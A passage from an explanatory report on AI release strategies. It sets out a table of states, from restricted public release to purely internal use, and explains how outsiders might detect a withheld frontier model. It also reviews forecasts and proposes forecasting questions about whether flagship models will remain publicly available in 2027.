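| Release continues, late and safeguarded | Anyone who pays gets a restricted version | Long but finite lags; limited blocks; a card for each flagship | Full release, because the public version has the same name |
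| Vetted access only | Approved customers | New models have application forms, while the public price list stops at older ones | A long partners-only stage |
| Products and results only | None directly; customers buy what the models produce | Discoveries, repairs or finished services from models that nobody can rent | A company expanding into a new business |
| No outside use | None | Heavy spending, incident reports, evaluators' findings and leaks | A company whose research has stalled |

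An outsider can tell the first three apart by checking whether people can buy access to the newest model without approval, whether anyone outside the company can send it requests, and whether anything it produces is used outside the company.

The last state is the hardest to recognise, since a company with a secret model and a company with no new model both release nothing. A company that keeps buying chips and persuading investors to fund them probably has results it can show them privately, but Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars without a product, so funding alone is weak evidence. Unexplained improvements in a company's small public models would be better evidence, because they could mean the company is training them on the answers of a much stronger, undisclosed model.

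A company can release some abilities to the public while restricting or withholding others. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI sold Astra for programming to anyone who paid, offered its strongest hacking abilities only to vetted customers, and published mathematical results from a model that nobody outside the company could use. Public release may end one ability at a time, starting with the most dangerous or most valuable.

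### Forecasts of public release

No known forecasting-platform question or large expert survey gives a probability that general release will end, although one may exist. The closest is the small 2026 interview study mentioned earlier, in which half of the participants who addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use. Stix and colleagues made a similar prediction in 2025 but gave no probability or date.

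A forecasting site could ask, separately for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whether the public will be able to buy access to a new flagship model without individual approval in the second half of 2027. The companies' price lists would be enough to settle this question. But a company could produce a "yes" by selling a weak model as its flagship, so the site should also ask whether an outside evaluator will report that the company's best internal model is more than a year's progress ahead of its best public one. This second question is more relevant to iterative deployment, but it may be impossible to settle if no evaluator is free to publish the comparison.
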